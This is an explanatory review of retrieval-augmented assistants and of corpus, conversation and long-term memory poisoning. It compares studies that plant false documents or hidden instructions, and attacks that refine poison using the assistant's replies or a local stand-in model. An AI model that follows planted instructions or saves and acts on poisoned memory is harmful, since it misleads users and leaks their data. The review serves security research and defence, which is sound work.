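# Multi-turn knowledge poisoning of retrieval-augmented assistants

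## How a retrieval-augmented assistant works and where false content can enter it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds stored texts relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers. Developers add these texts because a model's own knowledge ends at the date of its training data and is thin in specialist fields, and because its output can include fabricated claims. AI summaries in web search use RAG, and so do chatbots that answer questions from a company's own documents.

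The corpus is the collection of documents that the search step draws on. An assistant that answers from a corpus inherits its errors, including deliberate ones. Corpus poisoning means placing false or manipulative documents where the search step will find them. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that most published attacks target a single question put to a fresh assistant. In ordinary use, however, people ask follow-up questions, and many assistants save notes from one conversation and consult them in the next. Multi-turn knowledge poisoning is the attempt to mislead an assistant over several turns or conversations. The main question is whether repetition and memory make false content more effective or only give it more chances to work.

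### From question to answer

Suppose a shop runs an assistant over its policy documents, and a customer asks how long she has to return a laptop. The assistant replies that she has thirty days, and she then asks, "And if I've opened the box?" A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply, so her follow-up begins the second turn. The whole conversation is a session. Earlier turns, called the conversation history, stay in the model's input until the session ends and the system clears the model's working context.

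Her follow-up makes a poor search query because it mentions neither laptops nor returns. Many conversational systems therefore have a language model use the history to rewrite the new message as a question that stands on its own, such as "What is the return period for an opened laptop?" Zhang and colleagues built their multi-turn test system this way, rewriting every message from the full dialogue before searching. The search then uses words that the user never typed and that an attacker may not have foreseen, which is one reason ordinary poisoned documents did worse in their conversations than in single questions.

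The search itself compares numbers. Software has already split the documents into passages, and an encoder has turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar matters lie close together. The question gets an embedding too. For a question Q and a passage T, the retriever computes

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim is usually the dot product or the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It keeps the k passages with the highest scores, and k is often five. The score reflects topic and wording. Nothing in it measures whether a passage is true.

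Finally, the system puts the k passages and the question into a prompt, with an instruction to answer from the passages. It sends the model's answer to the customer and adds it to the conversation history, where it can influence how the system rewrites her next question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into six stages: outside sources, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly, generation and the delivered response. Its central point about security is that content planted in the outside sources can reach the response without the attacker tampering with the model or the user's message.

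### The memory loop

An assistant with long-term memory runs a second loop around the first. Long-term memory consists of entries that the assistant saves and can retrieve in later sessions, and the component that decides what to save, and in what form, is the memory writer. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the loop as a cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing. Let M_t be the state of the memory after session t. When the user makes a request x_t, the system first searches the memory that the previous session left behind:

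c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t).

Here ρ stands for whatever search method the memory system uses, and c_t for the entries it returns. The assistant does the task with those entries in its input. Afterwards the memory writer, U, updates the store:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t).

In MemoryDojo, the session record τ_t contains the user's request, the assistant's reply, and every document, message and tool result the assistant read while working on the request. Memories can be drawn from any of this content, regardless of who wrote it.

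Memory writers rarely keep such a record word for word. Some extract short facts, some maintain linked notes, and some build a graph of people and things. A false claim can come through this processing intact, paraphrased or in pieces, and Yang and colleagues count any of these outcomes as a successful insertion.

What triggers a write to memory also varies. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four cases. An explicit instruction may tell the assistant to remember something. The developer's standing instructions may tell it to save whatever seems relevant. The system may summarise a session when the session ends or the context fills up. Or the assistant may turn a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure. The text itself dictates what to store only in the first case. In the others the model judges what is worth keeping, and Dash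 and colleagues note that the instructions guiding this judgement are often vague. If the shop's assistant summarises its session with the laptop customer, the summary can record a wrong return period from a poisoned policy page as a fact about her case.

### Three places where poison can sit

Poisoned content can be in the corpus, the conversation history or long-term memory. These stores differ in how long they keep it and who can add it.

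| Place | How long the poison lasts | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Until someone removes or corrects the document and updates the index | Anyone who can edit or publish a source the corpus collects, including insiders |
| Conversation history | Until the session ends, or sooner if the system trims old turns | The user and the assistant directly; authors of retrieved texts indirectly, through the assistant's replies |
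| Long-term memory | Until the user or the system deletes, replaces or expires the entry | The memory writer directly; indirectly, anyone whose text the assistant reads during a session |

How hard it is for an attacker to write to a corpus depends on where its documents come from. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers could poison a corpus gathered from the internet by editing Wikipedia, posting fake news or hosting malicious websites, and that insiders could poison a company's private documents. It cites an earlier estimate, which it describes as conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. A poisoned page in a shared corpus can reach every user whose question leads the assistant to retrieve it.

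Long-term memory usually belongs to one user, and outsiders normally have no direct access to it. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read the memory, alter it or send messages as the user. Such an attacker can still write a web page, email or document that the assistant will process during ordinary work.

False content that enters in one of these places can spread to another. A search can bring a poisoned page into the model's input, the assistant can repeat its false claim in a reply, and the memory writer can save that reply. Correcting the page afterward does not change the saved entry. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way of tracking where a stored entry came from, so a claim from a stranger's website may reappear months later as if it were something the assistant had learned about its user.

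### False facts and hidden instructions

Planted content can contain false facts or hidden instructions. A false fact, such as a wrong return period, misleads the assistant as it does its normal job of answering from the texts it is given. A hidden instruction is a command inside material the assistant reads, and it succeeds when the model treats that material as though the user or the developer had written it. Planting such instructions is usually called indirect prompt injection. Xu and colleagues assign the two to different attack surfaces, one for poisoned knowledge and one for retrieved text that carries instructions, though some attacks belong to both.

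Memory blurs the distinction between instructions and false content. Once an assistant follows an instruction to save a false statement, its memory may contain only what looks like an innocent fact. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents how a user wants invoices forwarded. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the supposed preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

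Whether commands or plausible statements get into memory more easily depends on the assistant. Dash and colleagues tested two agents (assistants that carry out tasks with tools), OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the same model. OpenClaw saved the content of explicit commands in 18% of tests and plausible false facts in 8%. HERMES, which has a looser policy on what to keep, saved commands in 43% of tests and false facts in 65%. A filter for command-like language would find little to flag in plausible false facts, which HERMES saved more often than commands.

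### The baseline for a single question

PoisonedRAG is the usual baseline for claims that conversation or memory strengthens an attack. Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, each with its own corpus: Natural Questions, based on real Google searches, with 2.7 million texts; HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, with 5.2 million; and MS-MARCO, based on Bing searches, with 8.8 million. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, had GPT-4 produce a wrong answer to each question, and added five poisoned texts per question to the corpus. The retriever passed its top five results to PaLM 2, a Google model of the time. In the stricter version of the test, the attacker could not read the corpus or query the retriever or the model.

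The attack success rate is the share of target questions for which the output contained the attacker's chosen answer. It was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. The 90% figure in the paper's abstract is based on these results. For 1,000 other questions tested with the poisoned Natural Questions corpus, the system retrieved a poisoned text in 0.3% of cases and never changed its answer.

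Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a poisoned text must meet. It must rank among the top k for the target question (the retrieval condition) and, once in the model's input, lead the model to the wrong answer (the generation condition). Each of their texts has one part for each condition. They also tested rival attacks that were designed to meet only one. On Natural Questions, texts made only to rank well took practically all of the top five places but produced the attacker's answer at most 3% of the time. Texts made only to persuade produced it 69% of the time, even though the retriever found just under half of them. It found that many because a false account of a subject tends to resemble questions about that subject.

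These numbers are high partly because the design favored the attacker. Each question had five poisoned texts and the system retrieved only five texts, nearly all of them poisoned, so the model rarely had a true text to compare with the false ones. When Zou and colleagues retrieved fifty texts instead, about nine in ten were clean, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA, down from 99%. Rewording the question before the search reduced success less, from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

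Zhang and colleagues later ran the original code in their own benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, and measured a much lower success rate of 62% on Natural Questions, or 64% when the attacker knew the retriever's parameters. The poisoned texts ranked as highly in retrieval as before, but they led the model to give the attacker's answer less often. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the model that wrote the poisoned texts, which by default was also GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the success rates against the same answering model rose to 84% and 86%.

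That does not explain the whole difference. With GPT-4 both writing and answering, the benchmark recorded 80% in the stricter setting, where Zou and colleagues had reported 97%. The studies used different questions and scored the answers differently. Zou and colleagues looked for the target phrase anywhere in the output, and their figure fell to 92% when they checked the GPT-4 answers by hand. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge each answer.

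The two studies reached opposite results on whether false facts or instructions work better. On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues measured a success rate of 62% for planted instructions and 97% for false texts. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured 94% for instructions and 62% for false texts. This is partly because the planted instructions ranked lower in retrieval in Zou and colleagues' experiment. The two studies also used different answering models. A ranking of attacks from one system therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

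Adding true texts had a larger effect than any of these. Zhang and colleagues added thirty extra correct passages per target question to the Natural Questions corpus, and the attack's success rate fell to between 3% and 5%. This test favors the defender, because they had the passages written for exactly those questions and worded to rank highly, and few real corpora hold thirty such passages on any subject. Still, the result suggests that the high baseline applies to questions on which the corpus has little true material to compete with the false.

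### More tries or a stronger attack

Long conversations raise the chance that something goes wrong at least once, even if every question is as safe as the one before. Suppose each of n questions has an independent chance p of getting a corrupted answer. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success for the attacker is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a 5% risk per question (p) and 20 questions (n), the chance of at least one corrupted answer is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. At 60 questions it is about 95%. The chance rises only because more questions are asked. Each question still carries a 5% risk, so on average one answer in twenty is corrupted however long the conversation lasts.

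Compounding means that earlier interactions make a later attack more likely to succeed, beyond giving the attacker more tries. Researchers can detect it by putting the same question to an assistant that has been through the earlier interactions and to a fresh one, with the same poisoned texts available to both, and comparing the attack's success rates. A rising count of conversations with at least one failure is not evidence of compounding. Neither is a finding that assistants misled once are more likely than others to be misled again, because the early success may only reflect a more susceptible system or a better-written poisoned text.

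Real questions are also seldom independent. If a customer asks about the same return period twenty times and the same poisoned page comes up each time, the answers will tend to be all correct or all wrong, and the chance of at least one failure may stay close to 5%. The formula gives a reference point for the simplest case, but a study that reports only the "at least once" figure doesn't show how far its own case departs from it. For this reason, Yang and colleagues, who followed single poisoned messages through as many as sixty sessions, report both the share of runs in which the attacker's objective was met at least once after the poisoned session and the share of all later tasks on which it was met.

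Three more terms describe what poison does over time. Persistence means the original poisoned entry remains and the system retrieves it again. In the shop example, a wrong return period saved in March is retrieved again in June. Accumulation means several separate inputs together produce an effect that one alone would not. One document might say that a certain laptop belongs to a clearance range, and another that clearance goods are not returnable. It takes both to mislead someone about the laptop. Propagation means the assistant writes the poison into other memory entries while doing later tasks. It might use the March entry to draft a reply to the customer. Once the memory writer saves that reply, deleting the March entry no longer removes the claim.

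None of these is compounding on its own. An entry that persists gives the attacker more attempts, with the same chance of success each time. Propagation can lead to compounding if extra copies make retrieval more likely or make the claim look better supported. It adds little if the assistant already retrieved the original every time.

### The product of three rates

For poison in long-term memory to change what an assistant does later, the memory writer has to save it, a later search has to return it, and the model has to act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, evaluate attacks in these same stages. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the poison gets saved. The retrieval rate is the share of saved entries that come back in a later session, and the use rate is the share of retrieved entries that change behaviour. The chance that an attempt succeeds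 from end to end is their product:

write rate × retrieval rate × use rate.

In an invented example with a write rate of 60%, a retrieval rate of 50% and a use rate of 40%, the attack has a 12% chance of affecting a given later session. A researcher who measured only writes could correctly report 60% success, while one who measured all three steps could correctly report 12%. If the sessions are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one effect over five later sessions is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8^5), or about 40%, where 0.8 is the chance that a saved entry has no effect in a given session. Treating the sessions as five independent draws at 12% would give 47%, which is too high because all five depend on the same initial write.

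The multiplication is valid only if each rate is measured on the cases that passed the previous step, within the same set of attacks. Combining a write rate from one experiment with a use rate from another can be badly misleading, because the poison that is easiest to save may be among the least effective afterwards. Dash and colleagues found an example in OpenClaw. Commands set to take effect when the user gave a routine confirmation had the highest write rate of any attack type, 68%, but only 14% of the saved entries influenced a later session. Plain explicit commands were saved in 18% of tests and then influenced 44% of the follow-ups.

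Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the write rate, whereas Zou and colleagues use it for corrupted answers. Dash and colleagues' "retrieval success rate" is the share of saved entries that altered the assistant's behaviour in a follow-up session on a related subject, so it covers both retrieval and use. Averaged over the attack types, OpenClaw had a write rate of 34.25% and a retrieval success rate of 17.40%, compared with 66.67% and 64.70% for HERMES. Multiplying each agent's two averages gives roughly 6% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, about a sevenfold difference, although their write rates differ only twofold. Dash and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how the agents read their memories. HERMES loads its saved entries into the model's input at the start of every session, which makes retrieval nearly automatic, while OpenClaw consults its store only when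 the model initiates a search.

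## Why a preceding conversation weakens ordinary poisoned documents

PoisonedRAG reached its high success rates on questions that opened a conversation. Two experiments have roughly compared this setting with one where the target question comes several turns in, and in both, the planted wrong answers came up less often in the later turns. This is evidence against the idea that earlier talk on a subject makes poison stronger. But the earlier turns were free of poison, so neither experiment shows what happens after an assistant has already given a false answer.

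### One document, with and without earlier dialogue

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AuthChain, a method that aims to achieve with one poisoned document what PoisonedRAG does with five. A lone false document has to outweigh both the true ones beside it and whatever the model learned in training. To compete with the true documents, AuthChain uses a language model to identify what the question asks for, the people or things it names, and how they relate to each other. The false document covers all of these links, so it looks like a complete chain of evidence, while each true document may supply only a piece. It also attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and gives it a recent date, so the answer seems more current than what the model learned in training.

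Chang and colleagues used 100 questions from each of PoisonedRAG's three question sets, with one poisoned document and five retrieved passages per question. For the conversational version, they had language models write three rounds of related dialogue leading up to each question. They gave the model this dialogue as history, then asked the original question unchanged. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and an attack counted as successful if the output contained the attacker's answer. They ran the same test on PoisonedRAG, cut down to one document, and on HijackRAG, which combines a copy of the question with a command to give the attacker's answer.

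| Question set | AuthChain, single question → after dialogue | PoisonedRAG, single question → after dialogue | HijackRAG, single question → after dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90% → 61% | 69% → 27% | 57% → 48% |
| MS-MARCO | 74% → 54% | 47% → 16% | 39% → 28% |
| Natural Questions | 74% → 57% | 54% → 24% | 40% → 29% |

All nine success rates fell when dialogue came before the question. PoisonedRAG lost about 60% of its success on average across the three sets, while AuthChain lost 28% and HijackRAG 23%. HijackRAG was the weakest attack on single questions, but it did better than PoisonedRAG on every set when dialogue came first. Each rate is based on 100 questions, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but PoisonedRAG's drops are too large for that.

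Chang and colleagues suggest that the dialogue may have supplied evidence for the correct answer, but they did not test this, for instance by comparing dialogues with and without such evidence. Their design makes a drop in retrieval of the poisoned document a less likely explanation. The final question kept its original wording, so the document should have matched it as well as before, unless the system also used the dialogue in its search. They don't specify whether it did, and they give no retrieval rate for the conversations.

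### A reworded question and a different search

Zhang and colleagues changed the question as well as the history. They had a language model write a five-turn conversation from the target question and its correct answer. The first four turns contained questions and replies that introduced the relevant names. The fifth contained only a question, which reworded the target question and replaced the names with pronouns. The system searched with a standalone rewrite of that question, then gave the answering model the dialogue, the five retrieved passages and the user's short question. The poisoned texts had been written for the original question.

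The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini answering questions from Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues measure retrieval with an F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned with the share of planted texts that were retrieved. With five planted texts and five retrieved passages, these two shares are equal, so the F1 score is simply the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned. The last row is CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to make each poisoned text effective on its own.

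| Attack (attacker has no access to the retriever) | Attack success, single question → conversation | Poisoned share of the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% → 44% | 96% → 65% | 27% → 49% |
| Planted instructions | 94% → 17% | 91% → 52% | 2% → 58% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% → 48% | 95% → 64% | 4% → 36% |

Across the seven answering models that Zhang and colleagues tested in conversation, PoisonedRAG's success rate ranged from 26% to 46%, and planted instructions' from 2% to 29%. Planted instructions were therefore the most weakened attack in this experiment, although they were the least weakened in Chang and colleagues'. The wording of the last question may explain the difference. The benchmark's planted instructions tell the model how to answer the target question, but the model was given a short question full of pronouns instead. HijackRAG's instruction does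 not depend on a particular question, and Chang and colleagues repeated the original question exactly anyway.

### How much rewriting explains

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in attack success to query rewriting. Their retrieval figures support this, since the poisoned share of the top five passages fell by about a third for PoisonedRAG and by more for planted instructions. If an attack's success shrank in proportion to its share of the retrieved passages, PoisonedRAG's success rate would fall from 62% to 42%, close to the 44% they measured. Planted instructions would fall from 94% to 54%, but the measured figure was 17%. Lost retrieval could account for nearly all of PoisonedRAG's decline but only about half of the decline for planted instructions. This is only a rough estimate, because one persuasive passage may sometimes be enough and three may sometimes fail.

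Different wording alone does not usually have such a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased single questions from Natural Questions before the search, PoisonedRAG stayed at 62% and planted instructions went from 94% to 93%. Paraphrasing never lowered AuthChain's success by more than six points on any of six models and three question sets, and it often raised success slightly on HotpotQA. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports that searching with five rewritten versions of each question still reliably found the pair of documents its attack plants. However, *Confundo* (2026) found that even slight rephrasing can halve the effectiveness of existing attacks.

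A paraphrase normally keeps the names and details of the question. When an assistant turns the latest message in a conversation into a search query, it has to recover them from earlier turns, and it can drop some or add others. Suppose an attacker has prepared a page for "How long do I have to return a laptop after opening it?" A paraphrase of that question still concerns opened laptops. But if a customer has spent four turns on a particular model, its warranty and a missing charger, the assistant may search for all of these, and the page may match less well. This weakens poisoned documents that copy one expected question more than those that cover the subject broadly.

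### How much true evidence explains

Rewriting can't easily explain Chang and colleagues' results, because their last question did not change. True evidence in the conversation history is a plausible cause of those results, and it may also have contributed to the benchmark's. The model that wrote the benchmark's conversations had the correct answer and instructions to write informative replies that led toward the target question, so some replies may well have contained the answer or facts that point to it.

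True evidence can weaken poison without any conversation, as the benchmark's test with thirty added passages per question showed. Adding only five passages cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 11%. This was partly because the new passages displaced poisoned ones, whose share of the top five fell by half to 48%. By the rule of thumb, halving that share would lower the success rate only to 31%. The larger drop suggests that the true passages also weakened the poison that remained.

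A separate experiment by Chang and colleagues also supports this. They took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any search and made false documents by swapping the answers in genuine ones. Averaged across three GPT models, the plain false documents succeeded 32% of the time when half of the documents were correct and 9% when three quarters were. The success rate of versions with AuthChain's claims of authority fell only from 61% to 45%, which is consistent with AuthChain's smaller loss in conversation. The benchmark shows the same pattern for CorruptRAG-AK, which kept a 50% success rate when the corpus gained five true passages per question. That was by far the highest rate among the seven attacks that plant a specific wrong answer, and CorruptRAG-AK was also the most successful of them in conversation with GPT-4o-mini.

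Still, a true passage in the search results may affect a model's answer differently from a true statement in an earlier reply. Two further tests would separate the explanations, one using the original question with the full history and the other using the rewritten question with no history. Chang and colleagues' setup resembles the first test, but it used a different model, different dialogues and different poison, so comparing it with the benchmark cannot replace a controlled test.

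Some of the drop may have nothing to do with either explanation. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 often failed to answer in the simulated conversations even with no poisoned text in their context, and an assistant that answers fewer questions also gives fewer false answers. The benchmark includes attacks meant to make the assistant reply "I don't know" whenever a trigger phrase appears. In conversation, the search retrieved none of the poisoned texts for these attacks, but GPT-4o-mini still gave that reply in 20% to 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 55% to 64%. With planted instructions in the corpus, GPT-4.1 gave the attacker's answer only 4% of the time but the correct one only 10% of the time, so users benefit much less than the fall in attack success suggests.

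Older models and artificial dialogues limit both experiments. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the benchmark's newest models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are from early 2025. Language models wrote all the dialogues, which stay on the subject and lead directly to the target question. Real customers change the subject, and a history about something else would offer less evidence for the right answer. The most important limit is that the poison targeted only the last question. The earlier replies were scripted rather than generated by an assistant searching the poisoned corpus, so they could support the right answer but had little chance of helping the attacker.

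### When the false answer comes early

An attacker who expects follow-up questions could plant documents for the first question too. The assistant's false reply would then stay in the conversation history while the user builds on it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this case, but no published experiment appears to have poisoned a corpus for an early question and tracked the false answer through later turns.

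The closest study is *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, by Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026). They ran fifteen-turn conversations about ten facts from mathematics, science, history and geography. They established the truth in the first four turns, introduced a false claim in one of five ways in the fifth, and continued for ten more. They counted a reply as adopting the claim if it affirmed or built on it.

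Putting the false claim into the assistant's own previous reply had almost no effect. Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite adopted it in 0.1% of later replies. Presenting the same claim as a verified retrieval result raised this to 68.2%, even though the true fact was still in the conversation history. GLM-4.5-Air adopted the fake retrieval result in 15.8% of replies. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted a false claim under any of the five conditions, including a direct order to treat the claim as true.

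The 68.2% figure suggests that true earlier turns do not reliably protect a conversation. For at least one 2026 model, a passage that appeared authoritative outweighed them. Across all five conditions, Gemini did not return to the truth by the last turn in 26.1% of the conversations where it had adopted a false claim. GLM recovered in 94.5% of its affected conversations.

These results are only a rough guide to how a poisoned assistant would behave. The facts included elementary arithmetic and other common knowledge, so the models could check a false reply against what they already knew, which they could not do with a shop's return policy. The fake retrieval result was part of the user's message and would have stayed in the history with the reply, so it is hard to tell which of the two made the claim persist. Giovanny and colleagues report 500 conversations per model, but these are ten repetitions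 of 50 set-ups, run at a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same each time, so the effective sample is smaller than 500.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) also found that the outcome depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini corrected injected false facts over ten turns, while two versions of Qwen2.5-coder kept repeating them. False preferences lasted through the tenth turn on every model tested for persistence. Wang's injections could come through the developer's instructions or a tampered tool, both of which carry more weight than a web page would.

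Other work looks at ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how an early misreading of a task can stay in the history and pull later answers toward it. If U_t stands for the user's messages up to turn t and A_{t−1} for the assistant's earlier replies, the claim is that, on average,

p(correct | U_t, A_{t−1}) < p(correct | U_t).

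The paper cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which leaving out the model's own replies recovered much of the lost accuracy. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that altering the assistant's replies in recorded conversations changed later outcomes, although only some turns mattered. However, *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that good earlier replies can help a model keep track of safety or compliance conditions, while a model's own summaries can preserve figures that the user has since changed.

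These experiments are stronger evidence than counts of consecutive errors because they changed the conversation history and observed the effect. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions, GPT-5 answered wrongly 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% after a correct one. Earlier errors may have caused later ones, but the gap could equally arise because some patients' problems are hard throughout.

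How long a false answer lasts also depends on what the user says next. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that small open models almost never corrected a wrong answer when the user asked again or agreed with them, but often did when the user stated the right answer. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), models changed up to 50% of their initially wrong answers by the fourth turn, compared with about 10% of their initially correct ones, though the changed answers were not necessarily right. These errors were the models' own, whereas a poisoned answer comes from a document that the search can return whenever the subject comes up.

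Query rewriting could even help the attacker. Suppose a poisoned page leads the shop's assistant to tell the customer that her laptop is a clearance item. When she asks, "Can I still send it back?", the system may rewrite this as a question about returning clearance goods. The search would then find the shop's genuine clearance rules, which would support a false conclusion about her laptop. Nobody seems to have measured this kind of compounding. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compares models with clean conversations to test whether they recover after a user presses a false claim and then withdraws it. The false claim in that test comes from the user, so the search has no poisoned document to find again.

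## Attackers who question the assistant to improve a poisoned document

In the attacks described so far, the attacker planted a document without seeing how the assistant would respond. An attacker who can also use the assistant can learn from its replies what a false document has to overcome, and then write a better one. Each exchange can make a later document more likely to succeed, so the attacker's gains would compound even if the assistant remembered none of the exchanges. Clearing the assistant's context or deleting its memory therefore doesn't prevent these attacks. Some assistants also save material from users' questions, which gives attackers another way to poison them, but the attacks in this section don't depend on it.

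In *RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plants trial documents and learns from whether they work. In MONOLOGUE, an attack from *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker questions the assistant before planting anything.

### Learning from trial documents

RIPRAG's attacker can add documents to the corpus and ask questions, but cannot see the retriever, the answering model or the search results. A small language model writes a false document for a target question. The attacker adds it to the corpus, asks the question and checks the answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the small model to write more documents like those that earned high rewards.

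There are two rewards. The similarity reward for a document D, a question q and a false answer a is

r_sim = min[1, Sim(q, D), I(a in D)],

where Sim measures how far the document's wording overlaps with the question's, and I is 1 if the document contains the false answer and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker can compute this without contacting the target. The attack reward, r_suc, does require the target's reply. It is 1 if the assistant gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. The total is

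R = 0.8 r_suc + 0.2 r_sim.

Early in training almost every document fails, so the attack reward is nearly always zero and the model learns little from it. The similarity reward gives the model another signal to learn from. Documents that target the same question also tend to earn almost the same reward, so comparing them only with each other would teach the model little. Xi and colleagues therefore compare each document with the whole batch, which covers many questions.

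The RIPRAG paper tested its attack on the same three question sets as PoisonedRAG, with four answering models and ten retrieved passages. Its largest reported gain, 0.72 (72 percentage points), came on Natural Questions with GLM4-9B as the answering model, one poisoned document per question, and a retriever that merged the rankings of several search methods. In that setup, RIPRAG succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 22% for a version of PoisonedRAG tuned to a retriever that the target did not use. The ordinary version of PoisonedRAG, which needs no tuning to a retriever, succeeded 29% of the time, so RIPRAG's gain over it was 65 points.

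RIPRAG's typical lead over ordinary PoisonedRAG was smaller. It averaged 35 points across the 27 settings with the three smallest answering models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and 16 points across the nine settings with the much larger DeepSeek-v3.2-Exp.

Xi and colleagues also tried a simpler use of feedback, adding the result of each attempt to the writing model's prompt without any training. On the three smaller models, this beat PoisonedRAG by only 9 points on average. RIPRAG's lead is larger, but not all of it comes from the target's replies, since its training also uses the similarity reward. Removing one reward at a time gives a better idea of what each contributes. The figures below are success rates with Qwen3-8B answering, the simpler of two retrievers, and three poisoned documents per question.

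| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52% | 75% | 48% |
| RIPRAG without the attack reward | 48% | 76% | 20% |
| RIPRAG without the similarity reward | 9% | 24% | 6% |
| RIPRAG with both rewards | 72% | 82% | 78% |

The target's replies added 24 points on Natural Questions, 6 on HotpotQA and 58 on MS-MARCO. Without those replies, RIPRAG was no better than PoisonedRAG on two of the datasets and much worse on the third. This is good evidence of compounding, although Xi and colleagues don't report whether they kept the test questions out of training. If they did not, the results show only that an attacker can improve documents for questions it has trained on, not for new ones.

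Feedback also lets the attacker discover which kind of poison works best on a particular system. PoisonedRAG's tests and the later benchmark gave conflicting results on whether false facts or instructions work better, but RIPRAG's attacker does not need to know in advance. Many of RIPRAG's published examples contain instructions to the model or state the false answer repeatedly. Some state the true facts beside the false conclusion. These texts could fool the small models in the test, but a person reviewing the corpus would probably notice them.

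The same process can adapt to defences. When InternLM2.5-7B answered the questions, rewriting each question before the search reduced RIPRAG's success rate from 62% to 51% on Natural Questions, from 86% to 78% on HotpotQA and from 58% to 42% on MS-MARCO. RAGuard, a dedicated defence, reduced it to between 10% and 16%. But when Xi and colleagues gave the model that writes the poisoned documents more trainable parameters, the success rate against RAGuard rose to between 23% and 28%.

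### Questions asked before planting anything

MONOLOGUE's attacker asks the target question once, then holds a five-turn exchange about the answer to learn what the assistant bases it on and where its evidence is weak. A language model uses the transcript to write a single document that presents the correct answer as an earlier record and the false one as a later correction. In the shop example, the page would state that customers used to have thirty days but that the period has since changed.

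The attacker then refines the document on its own computers. A local stand-in model answers the target question from the draft, and another check determines whether it gave the false answer. If it did not, the attacker's software revises the draft. The attacker adds the document to the corpus only after this refinement, then asks the target question once more, in a fresh session, to see whether the attack worked. The attacker does not use that last reply to revise the document.

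Zhao and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of the three sets, and Llama-3.1-8B answered them using five retrieved passages. They counted an attack as successful if the search retrieved the poisoned document and a judging model found that the reply endorsed the false answer. MONOLOGUE succeeded on 82% of the questions from Natural Questions, 82% from HotpotQA and 40% from MS-MARCO. The rates were only two to four percentage points lower on questions the assistant had answered correctly before the poisoning.

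CorruptRAG-AK, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that doesn't question the target, reached 65%, 49% and 60% in the same test. It beat MONOLOGUE by 20 points on MS-MARCO and stayed ahead there with two other retrievers. Zhao and colleagues also tried three more answering models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Over all twelve combinations of model and question set, MONOLOGUE averaged 60%, CorruptRAG-AK 56% and AuthChain 53%. AuthChain also needs no contact with the target. Each attack had the highest success rate in four combinations.

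To measure what the probing contributed, Zhao and colleagues ran MONOLOGUE with no transcript, and again with one fixed transcript unrelated to the target.

| Transcript used to write the document | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Successes in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange with the target | 82% | 82% | 40% | 204 |
| Fixed transcript | 75% | 81% | 47% | 203 |
| None | 73% | 77% | 41% | 191 |

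None of the differences within a question set is statistically significant. The largest in MONOLOGUE's favor is nine points on Natural Questions, between the full attack and the version without a transcript (p = 0.078). A test with a hundred questions per set could easily miss a modest benefit, so these results don't rule out a benefit from probing. But over all 300 questions, the real exchange produced only one more success than the fixed transcript. It is therefore unproven that MONOLOGUE's attack compounds through what the attacker learns about this particular assistant.

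Other parts of the attack made a clearer difference on Natural Questions. Without the checks against the local stand-in, success fell from 82% to 72%. It fell to 60% when the document described a supposed correction without mentioning the correct answer, and to 55% when the document simply asserted the false answer. None of these components requires contact with the target.

All of these rates come from asking the exact target question at the start of a session, and the poisoned document has that question as its title. Zhao and colleagues did not test asking the question after other turns, which weakened every attack in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

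### Attacks that never contact the target

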